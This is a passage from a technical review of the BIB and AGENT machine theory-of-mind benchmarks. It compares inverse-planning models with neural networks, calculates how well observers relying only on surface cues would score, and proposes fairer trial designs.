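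Bortoletto and colleagues' network IRENE helps separate these explanations because it also uses the data files rather than images. It scored 48.5% on the Preference Task, about 51 percentage points below the hierarchical model, and poor vision can't explain that gap. The video transformer that Li and colleagues trained on pixels alone scored 73.7%, so the images contain enough information for a network to do better than chance.

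Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that a version of their model using three-dimensional observations performs similarly, but they give no scores for it. They also suggest that Bayesian methods could extend the model to noisy images. This is plausible for BIB's simple shapes, though a full set of results would make it more convincing.

### Built-in planners

The hierarchical model differs more fundamentally from the networks in its planners, which have a complete description of how BIB's world works, including the cost of each action, which squares are blocked and what happens when an agent puts a key in a lock. The networks had to learn all this from the background episodes.

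The instrumental trials therefore test whether a network has learned what the key does and can use this to predict the agent's actions, but for the hierarchical model they test only the prediction. Its score of 99.7% with a blocking barrier shows that it predicts correctly from the rules, but not that it could have discovered them.

The held-out trials in AGENT raise the same problem. They are meant to be difficult because the model has not trained on that type of trial, but most of BIPaCK's knowledge comes from its planner and physics engine, which the researchers do not hold out. BIPaCK can plan a path around a new type of obstacle just as it does around a familiar one, so a large drop in its accuracy would have been surprising.

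Shu and colleagues conclude that a model must represent how agents plan in order to match human performance on AGENT, whether it learns those representations or has them built in. BIPaCK, the inverse-planning model, had the same scene data as ToMnet-G, so the difference in their scores supports this conclusion reasonably well. The comparison doesn't show that the planner must be written by hand, since a network with different training might learn something equivalent.

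Infants also come to these experiments with prior knowledge, from months of experience with objects and people and perhaps from some innate expectations. A network trained only on BIB's moving shapes has none of this. But the hand-written planners may have too much knowledge built in, because no infant starts the experiment knowing exactly what a triangular key can do.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that their approach requires researchers to design an accurate model of the environment and of how agents act in it, which gets harder as the environment becomes more realistic and the goals more complex. But the approach needs little or no training, and its intermediate steps have a clear meaning. If it rates an outcome as implausible, a researcher can check whether the goal, the agent's efficiency or a particular move was the reason.

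### The assumption that goals are objects

In both models, an agent's goal is always an object. BIPaCK assigns rewards only to objects, and the hierarchical model represents preferences only between objects. Neither allows for the possibility that the agent wants to reach a certain place.

This matters a great deal in the Preference Task, because each object stays in roughly its own part of the grid during familiarization. Imagine a Bayesian observer that initially thinks it equally likely that agents care about objects or about regions of the grid. After eight trips to the blue object on the left, both theories have explained every trip equally well, so both still have a probability of 50%. After the swap, the first predicts blue with a probability of 90% and the second predicts it with a probability of only 10%:

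P(blue) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

This observer would be equally surprised by either outcome and would score at chance, even though its reasoning is faultless. The hierarchical model's score of 99.7% on this task therefore depends on an assumption it had before the first trial, that the agent prefers objects. The model learns only which object the agent prefers.

The assumption is still legitimate. Infants expect agents to pursue objects, while networks often predict a location, and Treger and Ullman see this difference as a reason to build infants' understanding into models. An observer could also learn the assumption from BIB's background episodes, where the agent keeps choosing the same object in varying positions. After watching a few of these, the imaginary observer would give up the theory about regions. The networks had 10,000 such episodes, and the first three still failed the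 Preference Task.

Woo and colleagues found that three-month-olds could learn whether a person was reaching for an object or for a place. Neither inverse-planning model can do this as it stands. Adding places to the list of possible goals would be fairly simple, and it would make the test more demanding because the model would then have to infer what kind of goal an agent has. BIB and AGENT have no agents that prefer a place, so their scores don't reflect this flexibility.

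Most agents in both benchmarks also fit the models' assumptions, because they are generated to want an object and take an efficient path to it. This gives the models an advantage, especially BIPaCK, since the same team built AGENT. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues didn't help create BIB, so their results are better evidence that the approach works on trials its designers didn't write. But they knew BIB's five tasks when they designed their model, and the step that removes unreachable objects closely matches one of them.

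### Tuning on implausible examples

The hierarchical model needed examples of implausible behaviour to set the weights of its logistic functions. BIB's training set has none, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues generated 220 synthetic episodes. They set the weights for the measure of puzzling moves by hand.

BIB's networks had no such help, although the help was probably small in practice. The episodes determine only a few numbers, whereas the networks learned a very large number of weights from the background episodes. Pairwise accuracy also depends only on the order of the two outcomes. If the outcomes differ mainly in how much the goal changes, as in the Preference Task, any negative weight will order them correctly, so −5 would work as well as −11.81.

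The weights matter more when the measures disagree. Suppose the expected outcome slightly changes the model's estimate of the agent's efficiency, while the unexpected outcome includes a move the model rates as improbable. The ranking of the two outcomes then depends on how much each measure counts, so tuning the weights on the synthetic episodes could change the scores considerably. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do not report the scores without this tuning.

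Gandhi and colleagues also helped the networks by scoring them on the worst-predicted step, after finding that this gave higher accuracy than the average. To make the comparison fairer, researchers could give a network and an inverse-planning model the same positions, background episodes and few examples for tuning. They could also test both on agents that pursue places. The network would still have to learn how to plan, which is the difference the comparison is supposed to measure.

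### Letting a language model write the planning model

The main practical drawback of inverse planning is that someone has to write the rules of each environment by hand. In several papers from 2025, a language model writes the rules instead. None of the papers' tests uses BIB or AGENT, but some require similar inferences about effort, preferences and keys.

Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, present LIRAS, a system that takes as input a series of images and the instructions given to human participants. A language model translates the instructions into formal rules for the environment, in the same planning language that the hierarchical model uses for BIB, and lists what to infer about the agent, such as its goals, beliefs, rewards or costs. A vision-language model then identifies what is in each square of the grid, and a Bayesian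 program does the inverse planning.

Ying and colleagues tested LIRAS on three kinds of scene. In one, a student walks around a campus looking for a food truck and can't see all the trucks at once. In another, an astronaut crosses different types of terrain and may pick up packages on the way, so an observer can infer what the packages are worth and how tiring each terrain is. In the last, a player collects keys to open doors and reach a gem. The table gives the correlation between each system's answers and human participants' average answers, where 1 is a perfect match.

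| Judgment | LIRAS | LIRAS without Bayesian inference | OpenAI o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food trucks: beliefs | .80 | .03 | .52 |
| Food trucks: desires | .75 | .19 | .45 |
| Astronaut: rewards | .87 | .20 | .33 |
| Astronaut: costs | .75 | −.08 | .80 |
| Keys: each opens one door of its colour | .79 | .57 | .73 |
| Keys: two needed for each door | .74 | .42 | .73 |
| Keys: each opens every door of its colour | .75 | .45 | .52 |
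| Keys: each opens a door of another colour | .74 | −.11 | .79 |
| Keys: two players working together | .78 | .53 | .81 |

The middle column is the most informative. There, the language model wrote the same rules and scene description but then answered the questions itself, and its answers matched people's much less closely. A good description of the environment was evidently not enough without inverse planning. However, the model was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was small even then. OpenAI's o3, a stronger model from 2025, used no separate inference program and was still slightly closer to people than LIRAS on three of the nine judgments. o3 is now more than a year old, so the size of LIRAS's advantage over it is weak evidence about current models.

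One example shows how the inference depends on the written rules. A player walks past some nearby blue keys and heads for a more distant one. If each key opens only one door, people and LIRAS rate gem B as the most likely goal, because a player who wanted one of the other gems would have taken the closer keys. If a key can open any number of doors, the distant key is also enough to reach gem A, and people and LIRAS rate A and B about equally likely, while the other systems still rate B higher.

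BIB's instrumental trials require this kind of reasoning, but Ying and colleagues give LIRAS written instructions that explain the rules, along with a list of possible actions and the size of the grid. BIB has no instructions. Using a language model makes it easier to provide this knowledge, but somebody would still have to write down what the key does, or a model would have to work it out from the videos.

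LIRAS could probably read BIB's 10-by-10 grid one square at a time. AGENT would be much harder because its agents jump and climb through continuous space, which Ying and colleagues say their planning language can't handle. They also had to regenerate the language model's output until the program ran without errors.

Another system, *AutoToM* (2025), automates more of the choice of what to infer. It proposes a Bayesian model for a question, uses it for inverse planning and adjusts it if necessary. AutoToM takes text as input, so Ying and colleagues asked vision-language models to describe their scenes in words. The descriptions contained so many errors and gaps that AutoToM's answers were unreliable.

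*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) replaces the planner with short programs, written by a language model, that describe how the agent might behave. Bayesian inference then finds the programs that fit the agent's actions. Each program assigns a probability of 1 − ε to the action it predicts and divides the remaining ε equally among the other actions. With eight possible moves and an ε of 0.08, the predicted move has a probability of 92% and every other move about 1.1%. Each wrong prediction therefore makes a program about 80 times less likely relative to one that predicted the move correctly.

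A program of this kind could represent "go to the left side of the grid" as easily as "go to the blue object", or describe an agent that always takes the same detour, so it would not depend on the assumption that every agent efficiently pursues an object. But the toy swap would again be ambiguous. The "left side" and "blue object" programs both fit all eight familiarization trials, so an observer that considers both needs something other than the agent's past moves to favour the one about the object.

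## Which trials can be passed from surface cues

Researchers write an inverse-planning model's planner and its list of possible goals, so it is fairly clear how the model reaches its answers. A neural network's score doesn't show whether the network inferred the agent's goal or relied on a surface cue, a visible regularity such as which object is closer.

A surface cue is a trap if it leads an observer to the wrong answer, and a leak if it leads the observer to the right answer without the inference the trial is meant to test. BIB's toy swap is a trap for an observer that tracks places, because the preferred object is never in its old place at test. BC-MLP scored 26.3% on the Preference Task because it tracked places.

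A model can pass half of AGENT's Goal Preferences tests without inferring the agent's goal, by expecting the agent to return to the same side. The same expectation gives the wrong answer in the other half, where the objects change places.

Gandhi and colleagues consider traps an advantage of the violation-of-expectation method over measuring how well a model predicts. The unexpected outcome is usually what some simpler rule would predict, so a wrong answer indicates which rule the observer followed. A right answer is less informative on a trial that can be passed from a surface cue, and interpreting it requires knowing how well an observer would score using the cue alone. Neither team published such a score, so the cue-only scores below are calculated from the trial designs, not measured.

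### Avoiding the harder obstacle in AGENT

In Types 1.2 and 1.4 of AGENT's Goal Preferences scenario, the harder obstacle at test always stands in front of the nonpreferred object. An observer could ignore the familiarization video, expect the agent to avoid the harder obstacle, and be right every time. The same shortcut works in Type 4.2 of the Cost-Reward Trade-offs scenario. In the other types below, both objects take equal effort to reach, so this observer can only guess.

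| Trial type | Object behind the harder obstacle at test | Cue-only observer (calculated) | ToMnet-G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Neither | .50 | .57 |
| 1.2 | Nonpreferred | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.3 | Neither | .50 | .67 |
| 1.4 | Nonpreferred | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4.1 | Neither | .50 | .82 |
| 4.2 | Less preferred | 1.0 | .97 |

Shu and colleagues think ToMnet-G relied on this cue in Types 1.2 and 1.4. The scores support this explanation, since a network that had inferred the agent's preference should also have done well on Types 1.1 and 1.3. Shu and colleagues also note that infant researchers design their controls to rule out such heuristics.

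If the four Goal Preferences types are equally common, the cue-only observer averages

(.50 + 1.0 + .50 + 1.0) / 4 = .75

ToMnet-G scored .84 on the whole scenario, far above the .50 expected from guessing but not far above the cue-only observer's .75. The gap may be even smaller. ToMnet-G's unweighted average across the four trial types is only .81, so its higher overall score suggests that the two leaky types make up about 58% of the trials. The cue-only observer would then score about .79.

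ToMnet-G's .82 on Type 4.1 is more impressive, because avoiding effort doesn't help there. However, the familiarization videos may contain another surface cue. The agent faces the medium and hard obstacles on its way to the more preferred object, and the easy and medium ones on its way to the other. So the hardest obstacle always appears with the object that the agent will choose at test. After enough training trials, a network could learn to pick that object without using information about whether the agent crossed any obstacle.

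It is unclear whether ToMnet-G learned this shortcut. Its score on Type 4.1 fell to .55 when it had not trained on the scenario, but that would happen whether it had learned the shortcut or the proper inference. The infant experiment by Liu and colleagues has the same pattern of obstacles, but the infants had no training trials from which to learn the shortcut.

Much of AGENT doesn't require the familiarization videos at all. In the Action Efficiency scenario there is only one object to reach, and the test video shows the obstacles and the agent's path. The same is true of the hidden-obstacle trials once the screen has fallen. An observer that planned perfectly but had never seen the agent before could get these seven types right, along with the three where the preferred object is easier to reach. It would have to guess only on Types 1.1, 1.3 and 4.1. With the 13 types weighted equally, its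 score would be

(10 × 1.0 + 3 × .50) / 13 ≈ .88

This estimate is close to ToMnet-G's .90 and a single adult's .91, but it is generous because it assumes a perfect planner. If the observer planned only as well as BIPaCK, it would score about .86, ten points below BIPaCK's score with familiarization.

Shu and colleagues came closest to testing this when they looked at cases in which BIPaCK had learned the wrong costs from its training trials. If BIPaCK did not update its beliefs after the familiarization videos, its performance fell by a further 10–15%. They don't report this drop for each type of trial, so we can't tell how much of it comes from not knowing the agent's preference.

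### The nearest object in BIB

A rule based on effort is less useful for passing BIB, because the preferred object is not consistently closer to the agent or farther away. The recurrent networks still predicted that the agent would go to the closer object in about 70% of Preference trials.

That doesn't mean they followed a strict rule, because guessing would produce the same prediction half the time. If a network followed the rule in a share *r* of trials and guessed in the rest, then

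*r* + (1 − *r*) / 2 = 70%, so *r* = 40%

The networks' training may explain this tendency, since no background episode showed an agent walking past a nearby object to reach one it preferred. Gandhi and colleagues also note that the familiarization trials matter in only one of the four background tasks, the one with two objects. In the other three tasks, which make up 18,000 of the 28,000 episodes, a network could predict well without them.

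To see how far such a rule could go, suppose an observer ignores familiarization and predicts that the agent will take the shortest path to the nearest object it can reach. The observer treats black barriers as solid but has no rule for green barriers or keys. When both outcomes are equally surprising under these rules, it has a 50% chance of passing the comparison.

This observer would score about 50% on the Preference Task, where the nearer object is the wrong one half the time. It would also score 50% on the Multi-Agent Task and on the comparison between rational and irrational agents, because the agent's path at test is the same in both outcomes and the observer ignores who the agent is and what it did before. The path and time controls have a single object and an inefficient path in the unexpected outcome, so the observer would get nearly all of them right.

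On the Inaccessible Goal Task, the agent always goes to the nonpreferred object. If the preferred object is nearer, the observer is surprised only when that object is accessible, which is the right answer. If the nonpreferred object is nearer, the observer expects the agent's choice in both outcomes and has to toss a coin. Its score is therefore

0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 50% = 75%

In the instrumental trials, the observer always expects the agent to go straight to the object. This is correct when there is no green barrier or an inconsequential one. In the blocking-barrier scenario, the agent goes to the key in both outcomes, so the observer can only guess.

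| Test | Nearest-object observer (calculated, %) | Video-RNN (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | 50 | 47.6 |
| Multi-Agent | 50 | 50.3 |
| Inaccessible Goal | 75 | 74.0 |
| Efficiency: path control | 100 | 99.2 |
| Efficiency: time control | 100 | 99.9 |
| Efficiency: irrational agent | 50 | 50.1 |
| Instrumental: no barrier | 100 | 99.7 |
| Instrumental: inconsequential barrier | 100 | 77.0 |
| Instrumental: blocking barrier | 50 | 62.9 |

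On seven of the nine tests, Video-RNN scores within 2.5 points of an observer that learns nothing about the agent. This close match doesn't prove that the network used the same rule.

The inverse-planning model by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues clearly doesn't depend on the nearest-object cue, because it scored between 96.6% and 99.7% on the four tests where the nearest-object observer scores 50%.

### Where Video-RNN departs from the rule

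The Inaccessible Goal Task provides the best evidence against the simple explanation. Gandhi and colleagues found that the video model frequently predicted a move to the enclosed object, which the nearest-object observer would never do. If a network picked the nearest object but took walls into account in a share *q* of trials, it would score 50% + 25% × *q*. To score 74%, it would have to take walls into account in 96% of trials, which is hard to reconcile with the video model's frequent mistakes.

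A less strict version of the rule fits better. Suppose an observer gives the nearer object a 70% chance when both are accessible, and gives an object a 95% chance when it is the only accessible one. The observer then gives the agent's choice of the nonpreferred object a 95% chance in the expected outcome and a 30% or 70% chance in the unexpected one, depending on whether that object is nearer. The observer gets every pair right, again without knowing what the agent prefers.

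Pairwise accuracy requires only a difference in surprise, so an observer that usually predicts a move to the enclosed object could still pass if it were slightly less confident of that move than when the object is accessible. An observer could therefore score above 75% by exploiting this leak.

Video-RNN's results with new shapes also fit the explanation poorly. A rule about distances and walls shouldn't depend on what the objects look like, yet the network's score on this task fell from 74.0% to 61.7% when the shapes were unfamiliar. Its scores on the path and time controls barely changed, so it could evidently still predict a path to a new object.

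The instrumental scores suggest that Video-RNN had learned something about green barriers, though not necessarily what they do. Suppose that it expected the agent to fetch the key in 23% of trials with a green barrier in view, whether or not the barrier blocked anything. It would then score 77% when the barrier was inconsequential. In the blocking-barrier scenario, if the barrier is missing from the unexpected outcome, the network would be right in that 23% of trials and guess in the rest:

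0.23 × 100% + 0.77 × 50% = 61.5%

This is very close to its score of 62.9%. Gandhi and colleagues say that the barrier is sometimes missing in this scenario but not how often, so the true figure could be lower. The calculation also doesn't work for BC-MLP, which scored 47.1% against a predicted score of up to 72%.

### Errors behind the video transformer's scores

Hein and Diepold built a video transformer (VT) that scored about 81% on the Preference Task, much higher than Video-RNN. They also examined its mistakes more closely than anyone else has for a network tested on BIB.

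They removed small patches of the familiarization video, one at a time, to find which ones affected the network's answer to the toy swap. VT mostly relied on the agent's first or last step. In 52.6% of cases, the most important patch came from the last two frames, when the agent has arrived or is about to.

VT also did almost as well after one familiarization trial as after eight. The agent makes the same choice in all eight trials, so one is enough to identify its preferred object, and the result isn't a flaw in itself.

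Both results fit Csibra's objection that an association alone would be enough to pass the toy swap. An observer that predicted any agent would go to the last object touched, if that object was accessible, would score 100% on both the Preference and Inaccessible Goal Tasks. It would score 50% on the Multi-Agent Task because it would make the same prediction for every agent. VT scored 80.8%, 85.5% and 49.2% on these three tasks, roughly the same pattern.

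VT had some trouble telling agents apart. In the Multi-Agent Task, it redrew the familiar agent in place of the new one in 27.9% of cases. Its training did little to teach it the difference, because the background episodes with several agents contain only one object. The old and new agents go to the same place, so a network can predict their moves without distinguishing between them.

On the Inaccessible Goal Task, Hein and Diepold measured the entropy of VT's final prediction, which is higher when the prediction is spread over more squares. The entropy averaged 1.47 when both objects were accessible, 1.10 when the preferred object was enclosed, and 0.58 in scenes with one object. VT's prediction was therefore more concentrated when the agent could reach only one object, though less so than when only one object was present. This is good evidence for the less strict version of the rule, in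 which an observer can pass because one scene is easier to predict than the other.

VT scored 34.1% on the comparison between rational and irrational agents. Its early layers responded differently to the two agents, but the difference almost disappeared in the later layers, so VT predicted efficient movement from both. Hein and Diepold think its error was slightly larger for the irrational agent because it had never seen such an agent during training. If so, VT was reacting to unfamiliar behaviour in the familiarization trials, and that reaction produces the wrong answer in this test.

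VT's mistakes with the key show most clearly that it can get the right answer for the wrong reason. In 47% of cases, it at least partly predicted that the agent's first step would land on the key, although the key was usually far away. In the background episodes, the key is next to the agent, so the first step does land on it. VT also often predicted that the green barrier would disappear near the end of the trial even if nobody had used the key, probably because the barrier was always gone by then in training.

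Despite these mistakes, VT was usually right about which outcome was more surprising. *Winning Solution of the BIB MVCS Challenge 2022* (Hein and Diepold, 2022) reports that VT scored 82.1% on the blocking-barrier trials when its errors are averaged over the test video, and 64.2% when only the worst-predicted step is used. This explains why later papers report different scores for VT. It also means that how strongly the results suggest VT understands keys depends heavily on the scoring method.

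Hein and Diepold tried to read the positions of the agent, its goal, the key and the lock from VT's internal activity, using a simple linear model. This worked increasingly well in the deeper layers, and they conclude that VT implicitly tracks these categories. But the agent stands at the lock for long stretches while the barrier disappears, so some of the apparent information about the key or lock may just be information about the agent. Recovering the goal's position also wouldn't show that the network had inferred a preference.

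No comparable study of AGENT seems to exist. Bortoletto and colleagues varied the training tasks for their graph network IRENE on BIB, which helps show where a rule comes from, but they did not test cue-only observers.

### Held-out trials and BIB's single split

Both teams designed their benchmarks to limit this problem. Shu and colleagues intended each AGENT trial type to block a simpler heuristic. They also held out trial types or whole scenarios during training, which should expose a network that has only learned the patterns in its training set.

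These tests exposed several weaknesses in ToMnet-G, but they did little to stop it from learning the harder-obstacle cue. If Type 1.2 is missing from training, the network can still learn the cue from Type 1.4, and vice versa. If the whole scenario is missing, it can learn the cue from Type 4.2. ToMnet-G scored between .88 and .95 on Types 1.2 and 1.4, whether training left out the single type or the whole scenario.

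Its score on Type 4.2 fell to .48 when it had trained only on Type 4.1, which strongly suggests that it depended on the cue. But changing the training set doesn't fix the flaw in the test trials. It is reasonable to expect agents to avoid unnecessary effort, and any observer that learned to expect this elsewhere would pass Type 4.2 without knowing what the agent preferred.

Gandhi and colleagues consider AGENT's held-out sets too similar to its training sets, and they chose a single split between training and test for BIB. They think behaviour cloning does worse on BIB than on AGENT because BIB's training and test tasks differ more.

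The cue-only calculations suggest another explanation. An observer that plans well but ignores familiarization would score about 88% on AGENT, compared with an average of 75% on BIB's nine tests. It would therefore find AGENT easier without having to combine or generalize anything. This can't be the full explanation, however, because ToMnet-G scored well below 88% whenever part of AGENT's training set was missing.

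BIB keeps its test tasks out of training, so a network can't learn a pattern that exists only in those tasks. But it can still apply a rule it learned from the background episodes, as happened when networks expected the agent to go to the closer object.

Gandhi and colleagues identified another such rule, going straight to the object, by reporting the three instrumental scenarios separately. The averages would have hidden it. An observer that always expects the agent to go straight to the object averages

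(100% + 100% + 50%) / 3 ≈ 83%

On the instrumental trials, Video-RNN averaged 79.9%, and IRENE reached 80.4% after training with no examples of a key opening a lock. An average of about 80% on these trials is therefore not evidence that a network has learned what the key is for.

### Better baselines and balanced trials

The easiest improvement would be to report a cue-only observer's score next to each result, instead of the usual 50% baseline. On BIB's Inaccessible Goal Task, the baseline would then be at least 75%, and Video-RNN's 74.0% would no longer look like a partial success.

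Hand-written rules cover only the cues someone has thought of. Researchers could check for others by training the same network without the familiarization trials. Its score would show how well it can do from the test video alone. A related check is to give a trained network the familiarization trials of a different agent, as Rabinowitz and colleagues did when they swapped ToMnet's character embeddings. If the predictions hardly change, the network wasn't using the familiarization trials.

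Reporting results by type of trial would also take very little work. AGENT already does this, which revealed the leak in Types 1.2 and 1.4. BIB's Preference Task could report episodes in which the preferred object is closer separately from those in which it is farther away. A network that picks the closer object 70% of the time, whatever the agent prefers, would score about 70% when the preferred object is closer and 30% when it is farther away. The combined score of 50% would look like guessing and hide the network's consistent bias toward the closer object.

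Fixing other leaks requires new videos. AGENT could include tests in which the harder obstacle stands in front of the preferred object. These tests could follow the familiarization videos of Types 1.3 and 1.4, in which the agent crosses a harder obstacle to reach its preferred object and so should do the same again for the same difference in effort. An observer that relied on the harder-obstacle cue would get these trials wrong, and would score 50% overall if they were as common as Types 1.2 and 1.4 combined.

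The possible leak in Type 4.1 is harder to fix. If each object were shown behind all three obstacles, the agent would cross two obstacles for the object it values more and only one for the other, so an observer could pass by counting visits. Liu and colleagues matched the number of visits to prevent this.

A different set of four videos would keep the visits equal:

| Object | Easy obstacle | Medium obstacle | Hard obstacle |
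|---|---|---|---|
| More preferred | Not shown | Crosses | Not shown |
| Less preferred | Crosses | Gives up | Gives up |

The agent's behaviour at the medium obstacle still shows which object it values more, but the hardest obstacle now appears with the less preferred one. If half the trials used this set and half the original, the hardest obstacle would no longer predict the answer. An observer could still count how often the agent gives up, but in the original set the count is the same for both objects.

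A more thorough solution is to use the same test video in both halves of a pair and change only the familiarization trials. One observer would see an agent that always chose blue, and another would see the same agent always choose red, before both watched it go to blue. The test video alone could not reveal the answer, so any observer that ignored familiarization would score exactly 50%. BIB's comparison between rational and irrational agents already works this way. VT's reaction to unfamiliar behaviour shows that this design can still fail, but two agents with opposite preferences would be equally familiar.

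This design wouldn't stop an observer from associating an agent with the last object it touched. To rule that out, the familiarization trials could enclose one object every time, so that the agent can reach only the other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect their model's beliefs about an agent's preferences not to change when only one object is accessible. If both objects are then accessible at test, a good observer should have no expectation about the agent's choice, while an observer that relies on association would expect the same object as before.

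*Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (Yi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of other theory-of-mind benchmarks, suggests a way to find out which part of a task is difficult. In the study, the language model GPT-4o converted stories into lists of events. A program then worked out where everything was and what each character had seen or heard, and GPT-4o used this record to answer the questions.

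On MMToM-QA, which asks what a person in a household believes or wants, GPT-4o scored 61.4% when it reasoned directly from the original material. It scored 77.4% with the list of events and 88.3% with the program's record. People scored 82.5%. Yi and colleagues conclude that models lose points on such benchmarks mainly because they misread events and lose track of them, not because they reason poorly about beliefs.

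The paper's own error analysis complicates this a little, because 27 of the 40 remaining mistakes it covered, drawn from two benchmarks, came from faulty reasoning about an accurate record. GPT-4o is also an old model, so its scores are weak evidence about current ones.

Researchers could apply the same method to BIB and AGENT by giving a network the position of everything in the scene and the length of the shortest route to each object. IRENE had the positions and still failed the Preference Task, which suggests that recognizing objects isn't the main problem. If a network that also had the route lengths kept choosing the nearer object, planning routes wouldn't be the main problem either, and the most likely remaining explanation would be that it had failed to learn the agent's preference.
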